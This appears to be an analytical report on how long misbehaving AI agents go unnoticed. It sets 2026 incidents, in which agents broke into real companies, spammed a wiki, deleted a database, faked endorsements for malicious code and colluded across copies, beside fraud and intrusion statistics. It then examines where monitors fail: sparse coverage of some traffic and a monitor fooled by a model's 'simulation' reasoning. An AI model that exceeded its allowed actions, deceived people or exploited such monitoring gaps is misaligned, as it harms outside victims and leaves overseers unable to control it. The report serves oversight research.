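The moderator's discovery was a first signal, but the agents continued for almost three more weeks. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, on a site that had received about 20 in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half the accounts even had names that referred to OpenAI.

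The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief burst in early July. TechSpot reports that the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, uncovered it in late August, about three months after it began. They too started looking because of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI may have found out much sooner. The researchers saw that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the wiki, and concluded that employees had probably discovered the activity and shut it down. If they are right, the delay was about 29 days. But the agents could have stopped because their training or test had ended. Reuters' unnamed sources said that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks by early September, which is too vague to show when they found out.

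OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the incident, but its statement didn't give the date it found out. The European Commission has received an incident report from the company but, Nolan reports, would not say when. The date it received the report would at least put an upper limit on how long the incident went unnoticed.

The start date is also uncertain. Agents had left test edits on another wiki on 11 May. Within hours of the Nightingale report, volunteers began finding more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported 12 more websites, with activity before and after the period the first report covered.

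### Several developers and one testing company

In May, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a security test run by Irregular. The model stopped when it identified the companies as real. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

The date when Google recognized the break-ins is unknown. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. It had learned of the open internet connection from Anthropic, which contacted it on 27 July, so its warning probably reached Google in the last few days of the month, between 57 and 91 days after the break-ins. Google might have found them earlier or needed more time after the warning to recognize them.

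We also don't know whether the three companies had noticed anything. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes Google as saying it "ensured the three entities were made aware".

Google doesn't consider the incidents a case of misalignment, because Gemini thought the companies were authorised targets. Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents in July, but after studying the transcripts more closely, it concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The explanation doesn't matter for measuring delay, because neither developer had allowed its model to break into real companies.

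Even less is known about Meta's incident. Meta revealed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Meta's statement, quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), compares this incident to incidents at other companies. It is not known when the break-in happened or when it was discovered.

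At least seven of the break-ins, four by Claude and three by Gemini, happened in tests that Irregular built or ran. They can't count as seven independent observations of how long agents go unnoticed, because the same kind of error made them possible and Anthropic's search probably helped to expose the others.

### Three days at a UK government institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, recognised its incident much faster. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a cybersecurity test took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it.

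On the morning of 28 July, AISI's network monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came about three days after the first unauthorised action.

The people the agent was trying to fool had also become suspicious. The Record reports that a GitHub user publicly identified the malicious code, and that the agent responded by rewriting the code's history and arranging more fake endorsements. The user must have spotted the code before AISI stopped the test, since the agent was still running to respond.

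Mythos 5 also uploaded the malicious package in Anthropic's tests. In both cases, it tried to spread malicious code through public software, and an outsider quickly noticed the code. AISI found out within days because a network alert reached staff who investigated it. Anthropic had no such alert and found out only when it searched its transcripts.

Timing may also have helped AISI, since its alert came a week after OpenAI's announcement, when any security team testing AI agents had reason to be suspicious. AISI admits the alert came from general network monitoring and that it had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. It is now checking past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

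### A deleted database and a series of firewall alerts

All these incidents happened during training or testing. The best-known incidents in ordinary use are much harder to miss. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The deletion took about nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane. Exactly how long it took someone to notice is unknown, but PocketOS's customers needed that data to run their businesses.

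This doesn't show that operators catch agents sooner in ordinary use. Most operators lack the staff and computing power to search old transcripts as Anthropic did, so public accounts probably under-represent quiet incidents in ordinary use.

In an earlier incident at Alibaba, the company's cloud firewall reported a burst of violations from servers where a team was training an agent called ROME. The violations included traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in from outside.

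The alerts kept returning at irregular intervals. The team recognised the cause only after matching the alert times with records of the agent's activity. We can't calculate the delay because the dates are unknown, but the first alert clearly came before the team recognised the cause, as also happened at OpenAI in June.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

The largest collection of cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 incidents so far:

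| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' abilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR scores each incident on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

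In its description of the catalogue, METR doesn't mention any record of how each incident was discovered or how long that took. The closest thing is the deception score, an AI model's estimate of how hard the incident would have been to discover reliably. But an incident that is easy to discover can still go unnoticed for months if nobody looks, as Anthropic's did.

METR found 18 of the incidents in its own tests, and most of the others come from developers' reports. But those reports can include incidents that users noticed, so the source of a report doesn't establish how the incident was detected.

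METR observes that none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcripts, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in the catalogue, and METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. METR also chose the 18 incidents from its own tests because they were interesting, out of more than 100 cases of cheating, so the catalogue can't show how often each type occurs.

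### The incidents side by side

The table lists the incidents in order of their start dates and includes the Hugging Face attack for comparison. The delay is the time from when the misbehaviour started to when the operator recognised it, except where the table notes otherwise.

| Incident | Start | First signal | Recognition | Delay | Detection channel | Did the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
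| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | Unknown | August | 6–8 months | Retrospective review | Unknown |
| Anthropic, three other break-ins | April for the earliest | About an hour after upload for the malicious package; otherwise unknown | 24 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | Retrospective review | At least two of three did not |
| PocketOS | April | Unknown, probably soon | Unknown, probably soon | Unknown, probably short | Visible damage | Yes |
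| Google, three break-ins | May | Unknown | Unknown | 57–91 days up to Irregular's warning | Probably Irregular's warning | Unknown |
| OpenAI, message board and Hugging Face attack | 13 May | About 26 May | 20 July | 68 days | Infrastructure alert, plus Hugging Face's evidence | Yes |
| OpenAI, German wiki | 24 May | 2 June | Unknown for OpenAI; late August for outsiders | About 3 months for outsiders | Search by outside researchers | Yes, as spam |
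| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | Unknown | By 12 August | At most 54 days | Retrospective review | No |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July or earlier | 28 July | About 3 days | Infrastructure alert | Yes |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | By 5 August | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alibaba, ROME | Unknown | Firewall alerts, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Infrastructure alert | No outside victim known |

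Victims tended to notice when the agent left something people could see or destroyed something they needed. The wiki's moderator saw strange pages, the GitHub user saw suspicious code, and PocketOS lost its data. Services Australia and at least two of Anthropic's victims didn't notice agents that broke in and read or copied files. Hugging Face was an exception, because its security alerts revealed a quiet break-in.

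The developers also remained unaware after the victims had noticed something wrong. The moderator saw spam and PyPI saw malware, and neither had an obvious reason to suspect that an AI developer had lost control of a test.

The delays seem to shrink over the year, from more than six months for the incident that began in January to about three months for April, under two months for June and three days for July. This isn't good evidence that developers were getting faster at noticing incidents, because most of the known delays, apart from AISI's, ended between 20 July and the end of August, after one disclosure had set off several searches. The January incident has a longer delay than the June one mainly because it began five months earlier.

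Right truncation adds to this false trend, because by 5 December an incident that began on 19 June could have a known delay of at most 169 days.

### Why these cases can't give a median

We can rank the delays for seven of the incidents if we assume that PocketOS noticed within a day and count Google's delay up to Irregular's warning. The median is about two months, but it would be a mistake to treat that as the typical delay for AI agents.

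The sample is too small even if we ignore how the cases were chosen. If they were seven independent, randomly selected incidents, each would have an even chance of falling below the true median. The chance that all seven fell on the same side of it would be

2 × (1/2)^7 ≈ 1.6%.

We could therefore be about 98% confident that the true median lay between the shortest delay (less than a day) and the longest (more than six months). If we dropped either the shortest or the longest delay to narrow the range, our confidence would fall to 93%. This would be of little help to an operator deciding how often to review its transcripts.

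The cases aren't independent or randomly sampled, so the real uncertainty is greater. Anthropic's and Google's incidents share a cause, and most of the searches had the same trigger. Nearly all the quiet incidents come from developers' tests, where agents are often asked to hack something and someone keeps the transcripts. An agent that handles invoices for a small company has different opportunities to misbehave and probably far fewer people checking on it.

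The median would also change with the mix of reported incidents, as Mandiant's did with ransomware. If OpenAI published 100 cases from its review, each with a 54-day delay (the maximum for the Medicare incident), the median would be 54 days regardless of the delays in everyone else's incidents.

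## Is a misbehaving agent more like an intruder or a dishonest employee?

A misbehaving agent looks like any other intruder to a company it breaks into, but it is closer to a dishonest employee for its operator, because it starts with a working login and a job to do. The choice of comparison matters because people take far longer to discover dishonest employees. The median workplace fraud goes undetected for 12 months, compared with 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigates.

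### A year to discover a fraud

The 12-month figure comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analyses 2,402 cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In each case, someone used their job to enrich themselves at their employer's expense, such as a bookkeeper who invents a supplier and pays its invoices into their own account. A third of the frauds were detected within six months, but 5% lasted more than five years.

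Tips revealed 43% of the frauds. Employees supplied 55% of these tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Internal audits found another 15% of the frauds, managers' reviews found 13%, and no other method found more than 5%.

| How the fraud came to light | Median duration, months |
|---|---|
| Police told the organisation | 24 |
| External audit | 18 |
| Confession | 14 |
| Tip, internal audit, management review, document examination or accident | 12 |
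| Account reconciliation (comparing two records of the same money) | 8 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 |
| Surveillance | 6 |

ACFE concludes that looking for fraud can uncover it up to four times faster than waiting for the police or a confession. But the frauds that police reported were also much costlier than most, so the difference may be partly a selection effect, as with intrusions. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months at organisations that carried out surprise audits, compared with 16 months at those that didn't. The audits probably helped, though organisations that carry them out may be careful in other ways too.

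The median also rose with the offender's position, from 8 months for ordinary employees to 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. One likely reason is that fewer people can check a chief executive's work.

Like dwell times, these figures leave out cases that nobody has found. They also leave out petty thefts that a manager handled without calling an examiner. The true median could therefore be longer or shorter than 12 months.

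### Surveys with an interested sponsor

Surveys of insider risk give shorter times, but they measure how long incidents take to contain. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. Incidents took an average of 67 days to contain, down from 86 in 2023, according to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026). Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* describes this as time spent on containment, so the figure may leave out the months before anyone noticed.

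The survey also counts outsiders who log in with stolen credentials as insiders, though Mandiant would count them as intruders (Ponemon, 2026, *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks*). More than half of the incidents involved careless or mistaken employees rather than dishonest ones.

DTEX, which paid for the study, sells software for managing insider risk. It benefits if readers conclude that insiders are expensive and that, in the words of its announcement, "mature insider risk programs" reduce the losses. OPSWAT, another security company, sponsored a separate Ponemon survey, which found that insiders had caused file-related breaches at 61% of organisations in two years, according to BetaNews' *Insider breaches hit 61 percent of enterprises*. Sponsorship is a reason not to rely on these numbers alone, though it doesn't make them wrong. ACFE also has an interest, since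 it certifies the people whom companies hire to investigate fraud.

### How employers find North Korean IT workers

North Korean IT workers resemble both intruders and employees, because they get hired under a false identity but then do a real job. Kutscher reports that 6% of the 2025 intrusions that Mandiant could trace began with malicious insiders, most of whom were North Korean IT workers.

They are hard to spot because they often do the job well. Fortune describes them writing and testing code, discussing bugs and chatting with colleagues. According to Verizon, some employers were surprised to learn that their top-performing recruits had lied about who they were.

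Unusual logins or equipment often give these workers away. KnowBe4, a security training company, hired one after four video interviews and a background check, according to Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024). Its security team noticed the new employee using the company laptop in unusual ways. The team cut off access within 25 minutes of the first alert, according to KnowBe4's *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere*. LevelBlue, a security firm, describes a suspected North Korean worker whom a client dismissed after 10 days because of unusual logins. Sophos analysts found another while hunting for a known North Korean group, because the worker used a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) that nobody else at the company used.

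*Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* (2026), by the security firm Huntress, shows how one discovery can lead to another. An Australian client already suspected three of its employees, partly because of the VPN they used. Huntress found that two of them had supplied electricity bills with similar misprints and links to an Arizona power company. An outside security firm told another client about a fourth worker, and Huntress found traces on that worker's laptop of a device for controlling a computer remotely. It then searched other clients' computers for similar devices and found a fifth worker, who had started 13 days earlier.

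Other employers find out from outsiders or from the worker. Microsoft tells customers when it sees that these workers have targeted them. IBTimes UK's *US Company Accidentally Hires North Korean For Remote Work* describes a company that dismissed a contractor for poor performance and then faced an extortion demand.

These published cases were detected much faster than Mandiant's median of 122 days, probably because security firms like to publicise their successes. Employers don't have to disclose that they hired such a worker. Verizon roughly estimates that there are a few thousand such workers, many of whom may still be employed.

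Almost all of the clues concerned the North Korean workers' identity or location, rather than their actions. Such clues don't help catch a misbehaving agent, because its operator already knows which model it is and usually where it runs. The operator has to recognise the misbehaviour from the agent's actions, which is how employers seem least likely to catch a North Korean worker.

### What an agent shares with each

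*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines a human insider as someone who betrays trust through potentially harmful behavior, and argues that the same definition works for AI. The security press adopted the idea after the Hugging Face attack. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) points out that agents can operate with legitimate credentials and improvise.

| | Intruder | Dishonest employee | Misbehaving agent |
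|---|---|---|---|
| Access at the start | None | A real account and a job | A real account and a task |
| Motive to hide | Strong | Strong | Often weak or absent |
| Record of actions | Scattered traces | Business records, which the employee may falsify | Usually a transcript |
| Who might notice | Security staff and outsiders | Colleagues, managers, customers and suppliers | Often nobody during the run |
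| Typical length of activity | Days to months | Months to years | Often hours, sometimes across many copies |
| What an investigator can do | Examine the traces | Examine the records and interview the suspect | Read the transcript, repeat the run and question copies |

Many agents are more like careless employees than dishonest ones. ISACA's *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat* argues that AI systems need no motive to cause a catastrophe. For example, an agent might misread an instruction and delete the wrong files. People usually discover such a mistake when they notice the files are gone, so the long delays in fraud cases are a poor guide to how long it will go undetected.

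### Why an agent might be caught sooner

An agent's transcript is a better record than most fraud investigators get, because fraudsters often falsify the evidence that would expose them. They created false paper documents in 39% of ACFE's cases and made no attempt at concealment in only 11%. An agent can lie in its final report, but the operator's software normally writes the transcript, so the transcript contains both the lie and the evidence against it.

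But companies also keep detailed accounts, and a typical fraud still lasts a year. Anthropic's January break-in likewise went unnoticed in its transcripts for at least six months.

An operator who suspects an agent can repeat the run, or give copies of the model the transcript and ask them to explain each step. The operator can question a hundred copies without alerting the original, whereas an accountant who is questioned may start shredding documents. The copies' answers may be wrong, though. Martin and Mercer warn that a model's written reasoning isn't a literal account of how it reached its conclusion, but add that people's explanations of themselves can be unreliable too.

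Repeating runs and questioning copies also can't help until somebody is suspicious, so they are more likely to shorten the time from first signal to recognition than the time before the first signal. That could still help a great deal, since about 55 of the 68 days at OpenAI came after staff first saw the message board.

Agents caught misbehaving have also made less effort to hide than fraudsters do, and few of the incidents in METR's catalogue could have fooled a user who looked closely. METR believes that most of the 24 incidents it took from public documents happened in real use, so the pattern isn't limited to tests. The catalogue probably omits agents that hide well, but ACFE's data also omit the best-hidden frauds, and most fraudsters who get caught had still tried to hide. The difference is probably real for current agents, though it may not last if training teaches later models to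 conceal more.

### Why an agent might go unnoticed for longer

A company may have 1,000 employees to supervise, while an AI developer can have hundreds of millions of transcripts to review. Software can process far more of them than auditors could, so volume alone needn't cause a long delay in detection. But the fraud figures give reason not to assume that software will solve the problem. About half of the organisations in ACFE's study monitored their data proactively, yet no more than 5% of the frauds were first detected by automated monitoring.

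Agents also lack colleagues who might report them. Since tips revealed 43% of frauds and employees supplied 55% of the tips, employees' tips account for roughly

0.43 × 0.55 ≈ 24%

of all the frauds that came to light. An agent working alone overnight has nobody at the next desk to wonder why it opened the payroll database. Customers, suppliers and strangers can still complain, as a GitHub user did about the agent in AISI's test, but they see only what reaches them.

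Other AI models could take the place of colleagues. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other's work. Copies of one model may share blind spots, or even join in the misbehavior, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. In ACFE's study, frauds by one person and frauds by three or more people both lasted a median of 12 months, but the median loss was almost six times as large when three or more people were involved. An extra agent that joins in may therefore add to the damage without speeding up discovery.

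Developers may also dismiss strange behaviour as a bug. An engineer who finds that an agent has skipped a test may fix the script without asking whether the agent has skipped others. An employer who caught an accountant inventing one invoice would probably check the rest. But developers expect software to go wrong and have routines for reporting it, while a trusted employee may get the benefit of the doubt for years. A bug report can be a useful first signal if someone compares it with similar reports. Otherwise, ten engineers might each fix one odd case without anyone connecting them.

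When many copies of an agent make the same mistake, the mistake can look normal. Sophos found the fake worker because no other employee used the same VPN. That method would fail if every agent in a company took the same forbidden shortcut.

More copies also give people more chances to notice, however. If each run has a 1% chance of being noticed, independently of the others, the chance that someone notices at least one of 100 runs is

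1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Once someone finds one case, they can search for the others, as Huntress did with the remote-control devices. But the chances of noticing each run are often not independent. If nobody opens the folder where the agents leave their false results, 100 runs are no more likely to expose the problem than one. Copies therefore speed up discovery only when each run has a separate chance of being noticed.

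### When a short delay is still too long

Human fraud usually takes time to cause its largest losses. In ACFE's study, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds detected within six months and more than $1.1 million for those that lasted over five years. A bookkeeper who steals through false invoices has to keep paying them to take more money, so each month of earlier detection can reduce the loss.

An agent may need only seconds to do damage, as when one deleted PocketOS's database in about nine. KnowBe4's 25-minute response was excellent for a human suspect but would be slow for an agent, which could alter 1,500 records in that time at one change per second. For damage like this, operators need safeguards in place before the agent acts, such as backups it can't reach and human approval for deletions.

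Many harms take longer, which leaves time to intervene. The attack on Hugging Face took hours to spread, and a false report does no harm until someone relies on it. Working fast can also expose an agent, because a sudden burst of activity may trigger an alarm or overload a system. It therefore makes sense to compare the detection delay with the time the agent needs to do its damage. A one-day delay would be extremely short for a workplace fraud but would have been too long to contain the attack on Hugging Face.

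### Which comparison suits which case

When an agent attacks outsiders, intrusion data is the better guide to how soon the victim will notice. The agent has no account on the victim's systems, so its activity can stand out quickly, as it did at Hugging Face. The agent's operator is more like an employer whose night-shift worker burgles other companies from the office. The operator sees only one of its own jobs running on its own machines, and may not find out until a victim complains. Some victims never notice, as with the Medicare portal, so the operator can't count on a complaint.

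An agent that misuses its operator's systems resembles a dishonest employee if it stays within its permissions and an intruder if it exceeds them. The retailer's agent in the earlier example logged in with a password it had found, which set off an alarm designed for intruders. If the retailer had given the agent access to payroll, the login would have looked routine, and the false entries would have been the only clue. The 122-day median for North Korean IT workers is a reasonable starting estimate of how long that kind of misuse would go unnoticed. An agent's transcript could shorten that time, while the lack of identity clues could lengthen it.

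Fraud is the closest comparison for an agent that falsifies its work. Suppose an operator asks an agent to check 500 safety inspections, and it reads 50 and invents results for the rest. No alarm goes off, because the agent has opened only files it was allowed to open. The result resembles a false expense claim, a plausible entry that nobody has much reason to question. Expense frauds lasted a median of 18 months in ACFE's study.

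Falsified work can also be discovered almost immediately. If an agent claims to have fixed a program that still crashes, the next user will find out. The delay depends mainly on whether anyone uses the result or compares it with an independent record. For the inspections, a manager could compare 20 randomly chosen reports with the originals. This would almost certainly expose an agent that had invented 90% of its results.

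## How fast can automated monitoring work, and what does it miss?

A developer could plausibly recognise agent misbehaviour within about an hour if an automated monitor runs continuously and staff respond at once. In the 2026 incidents, developers mostly took weeks or months, largely because they monitored their tests far less closely than everyday use. Monitors also miss some of the misbehaviour in the transcripts they scan, and they raise so many false alarms that people can check only a tiny share of those transcripts.

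### From a stored transcript to a stopped agent

Transcript monitoring starts when the operator's software stores what the agent wrote and did. A filter that uses little computing power, such as a keyword search or a small AI model, discards most of this material, and a more capable model reads the rest. If that model finds something suspicious, the system alerts a person, who decides whether the agent misbehaved and, if so, stops it.

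Each of these stages can add delay. Suppose an agent starts altering payroll records at 10:00 on a Friday, in a run that lasts until 18:00. The table compares a monitor that works overnight with one that works continuously.

| Stage | Overnight monitor | Continuous monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Friday 18:00, when the run ends | Friday 10:00, as each step happens |
| First filter | Midnight | 10:01 |
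| AI reader finishes | Saturday 02:00 | 10:05 |
| Alert | Saturday 02:05, by email | 10:05, to the phone of whoever is on call |
| Human decision | Monday 09:30 | 10:35 |
| Stop | Too late, since the run has ended | 10:40 |

With the overnight monitor, nobody recognises the misbehaviour for 71.5 hours. The AI reader takes only two of those hours. The rest is spent waiting for the run to end, for the nightly batch and for Monday morning, so a faster AI reader would barely shorten the delay.

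OpenAI's new targets resemble the right-hand column. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

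A severe alert should therefore lead to a pause within about an hour. But this is a goal rather than a measured result. The hour also starts only when the monitor flags the activity, so it excludes any time the misbehaviour went on before that.

Monitoring was much slower at Salesforce, whose Agentforce platform lets other companies build agents. In early 2026, its monitor took 12 to 24 hours to detect suspicious activity, according to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, notes on a March 2026 talk by two members of Salesforce's security team. The monitor, a pilot, learned each agent's normal behaviour overnight and then compared new sessions with that baseline. An agent that usually opens one customer record would stand out if it suddenly read the whole database.

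That delay came mainly from batch processing. Salesforce planned to score sessions while they were running and to shut down the most extreme ones without waiting for a person. The monitor would still need time to learn, and the security team expects many false alarms in a new agent's first 14 days. If an agent misbehaved from its first day, the monitor might also learn to treat the misbehaviour as normal.

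### Blocking an action or reading about it afterwards

A blocking monitor checks each action before it runs, so it can prevent the first harmful action, unlike a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a blocking monitor that the company built after its July disclosures. If an agent tries to break out of its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

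Other blocking monitors leave the agent running. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that denies dangerous actions and tells the agent why, and the agent can then try something else. Anthropic says the user gets a prompt only after three denials in a row. If an agent attempted something forbidden once or twice, the block would prevent the harm, but the user might never find out that the agent had misbehaved.

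False alarms also do more harm when a monitor can block actions. A mistaken flag on an old transcript wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a mistaken block interrupts legitimate work. In the cybersecurity tests during which its models broke into other organisations, Anthropic doesn't use auto mode or its cybersecurity classifiers (filters that block hacking requests), because they would flag too much.

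A monitor that reads an agent's actions afterwards has more context. An agent might make twenty small changes that are each harmless but together disable a company's backups, and a check on any one change could miss this. Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests, according to a security blog's summary of the company's risk report (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

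Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends combining checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single control can catch everything. It says these checks are most needed when the stakes are high, the agent has a lot of freedom, or nobody can undo the action. By that standard, a bank transfer needs a check beforehand, while a monitor could review an agent's web page draft the next day.

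### Testing monitors on incidents that have already happened

Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the three break-ins that it disclosed in July. The percentages below are shares of the agent's actions.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cybersecurity classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
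| Auto mode | 66% denied | 55% denied | 7% denied |
| Offline monitor, which reads afterwards | About 1% flagged, so probably missed | About 50% flagged | Caught, but only because the model remarked on the harm |

All of these results benefit from hindsight. Anthropic built the new blocking monitors after it had found the incidents, so it would be surprising if the monitors failed to catch them. A better test would be a kind of misbehaviour that the company hasn't seen yet.

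The cybersecurity classifiers succeeded partly because they flagged the hacking exercise itself. They flagged text within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), probably because the instructions described the exercise. When Anthropic scored only the agents' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the agents reached the internet. They would have prevented the break-ins by stopping the whole test, so developers can't rely on them when measuring how well their models can hack.

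Auto mode would probably have prevented harm in two of the three cases. It did badly on the internal research model, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise and auto mode has instructions not to block those. The low denial rate also makes it unlikely that a person would have heard about the problem. If each action had the same independent chance of denial, the chance that any given three actions in a row were all denied would be

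0.66^3 ≈ 29% for Mythos 5, but 0.07^3 ≈ 0.03% for the internal research model.

The offline monitor's failure is the most worrying because it missed the incident that Anthropic considers the most serious of the three, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. In April, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. If the version that missed the incident flags a similar share, it would have rated about 1% of ordinary traffic as more suspicious than the upload.

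When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions. Monitors may still need the reasoning, because in the internal research model's case it was the only clue, and the monitor flagged nothing without it. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, at roughly twice the cost.

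In April, the monitor flagged every transcript in an artificial set in which an agent schemed or did something dangerous. It flagged only five of seven real internal transcripts that staff had picked out for recklessness or security risk. Artificial misbehaviour may well be easier to spot than real misbehaviour, though seven cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring, and the best strategy worked almost every time. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to find the same weaknesses on their own, and it left the details out of its public report so that future models don't learn them. Some agents have already weakened or evaded monitoring, so a lack of alerts doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

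OpenAI says that if its current monitor had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Agents had reached the internet about three days before the breach, so an alert one day before it would have left time to stop the attack but could still have come about two days after the agents got out.

The claim also covers only the alert, and OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after the June alert. A replay can show that a monitor would have paged someone, but not what that person would have done. The new rule on pausing may matter as much as the new monitor.

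OpenAI also tried its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. Customers can already use it in OpenAI's coding product, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without it.

Like published dwell times, these tests leave out incidents that nobody has found, and a monitor may do much worse on those.

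### Nine million flags for four incidents

Serious misbehaviour is so rare that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms, which is called the base-rate problem. When Anthropic searched its old transcripts, the first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 1.9% of the total. Only seven of those, or about one in 1.3 million, came from the four incidents.

Anthropic left the review of flagged transcripts to Claude, and there were too many for people to review. At five minutes per transcript, one person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 426 years. Five minutes is optimistic, since a run can last more than a day.

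The first pass looked only for signs of internet access, so most of the transcripts it flagged were never suspected of misbehaviour. But the number of transcripts would also be a problem for a monitor that looks for misbehaviour. The table shows how many false alarms such a monitor would raise on 481 million transcripts, and how long one person would take to check them at five minutes each.

| Share of harmless transcripts flagged | False alarms | Time for one reviewer |
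|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 9.2 million | 426 years |
| 0.1% | 481,000 | 22 years |
| 0.001% | 4,810 | 12 weeks |
| 0.00001% | 48 | 4 hours |

Even if a monitor wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in a thousand, 22 people would have to spend a year reviewing its flags to find seven transcripts of misbehaviour. The problem is milder when misbehaviour is common. If agents cheated on their task in one run in a hundred, most of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

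Developers cope by adding more filters. In its regular monitoring of internal use, Anthropic passes the first monitor's flags to a second stage that discards 95% of them. Software then summarises the most worrying cases, and researchers read about 50 runs a week. The filters make the work manageable, but each one can discard real misbehaviour. If the first stage catches 90% of cases and the second keeps 80% of those, the whole system catches 72%.

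On two occasions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The first stage of the company's monitoring flagged both incidents, but the second stage didn't pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for more catastrophic risks. In a small trial, the company hid five transcripts of staged misbehaviour in a day's normal traffic, and the second stage passed on four.

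OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents also produces a manageable number of alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitoring covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, and none at the highest level. Staff deliberately testing the system triggered many of the moderate alerts.

The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out misbehaviour that both the monitor and employees missed.

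People also make mistakes at the last stage, when they review flags. Anthropic uses automated checks to find flawed training tasks, such as those an agent can pass by cheating, and asks staff to judge each flag. In spring 2026, flags began arriving faster than staff could handle them. Anthropic later found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

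### The runs that nobody monitors

A monitor can't catch anything in a run it doesn't read. Anthropic's monitoring covered some kinds of internal use thoroughly and others hardly at all, as rud.is sets out:

| Type of internal traffic | Share the monitors read |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answers from the most common agent tools | 100% |
| Reasoning and answers from other agents that use tools | 5% |
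| Consequential actions by the most common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic from agents that use tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02% |

A 25% sample is enough to catch part of almost any long run. A 0.2% sample isn't. Opus 4.7's attack on a real company took about 150 actions. If a monitor read a random 0.2% of them, the chance that it read at least one would be

1 − 0.998^150 ≈ 26%.

The offline monitor flagged only about half of the actions in that attack, which lowers the chance of at least one flag to about 14%. Any flag would still have to pass the second stage. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened in the traffic with 0.2% coverage.

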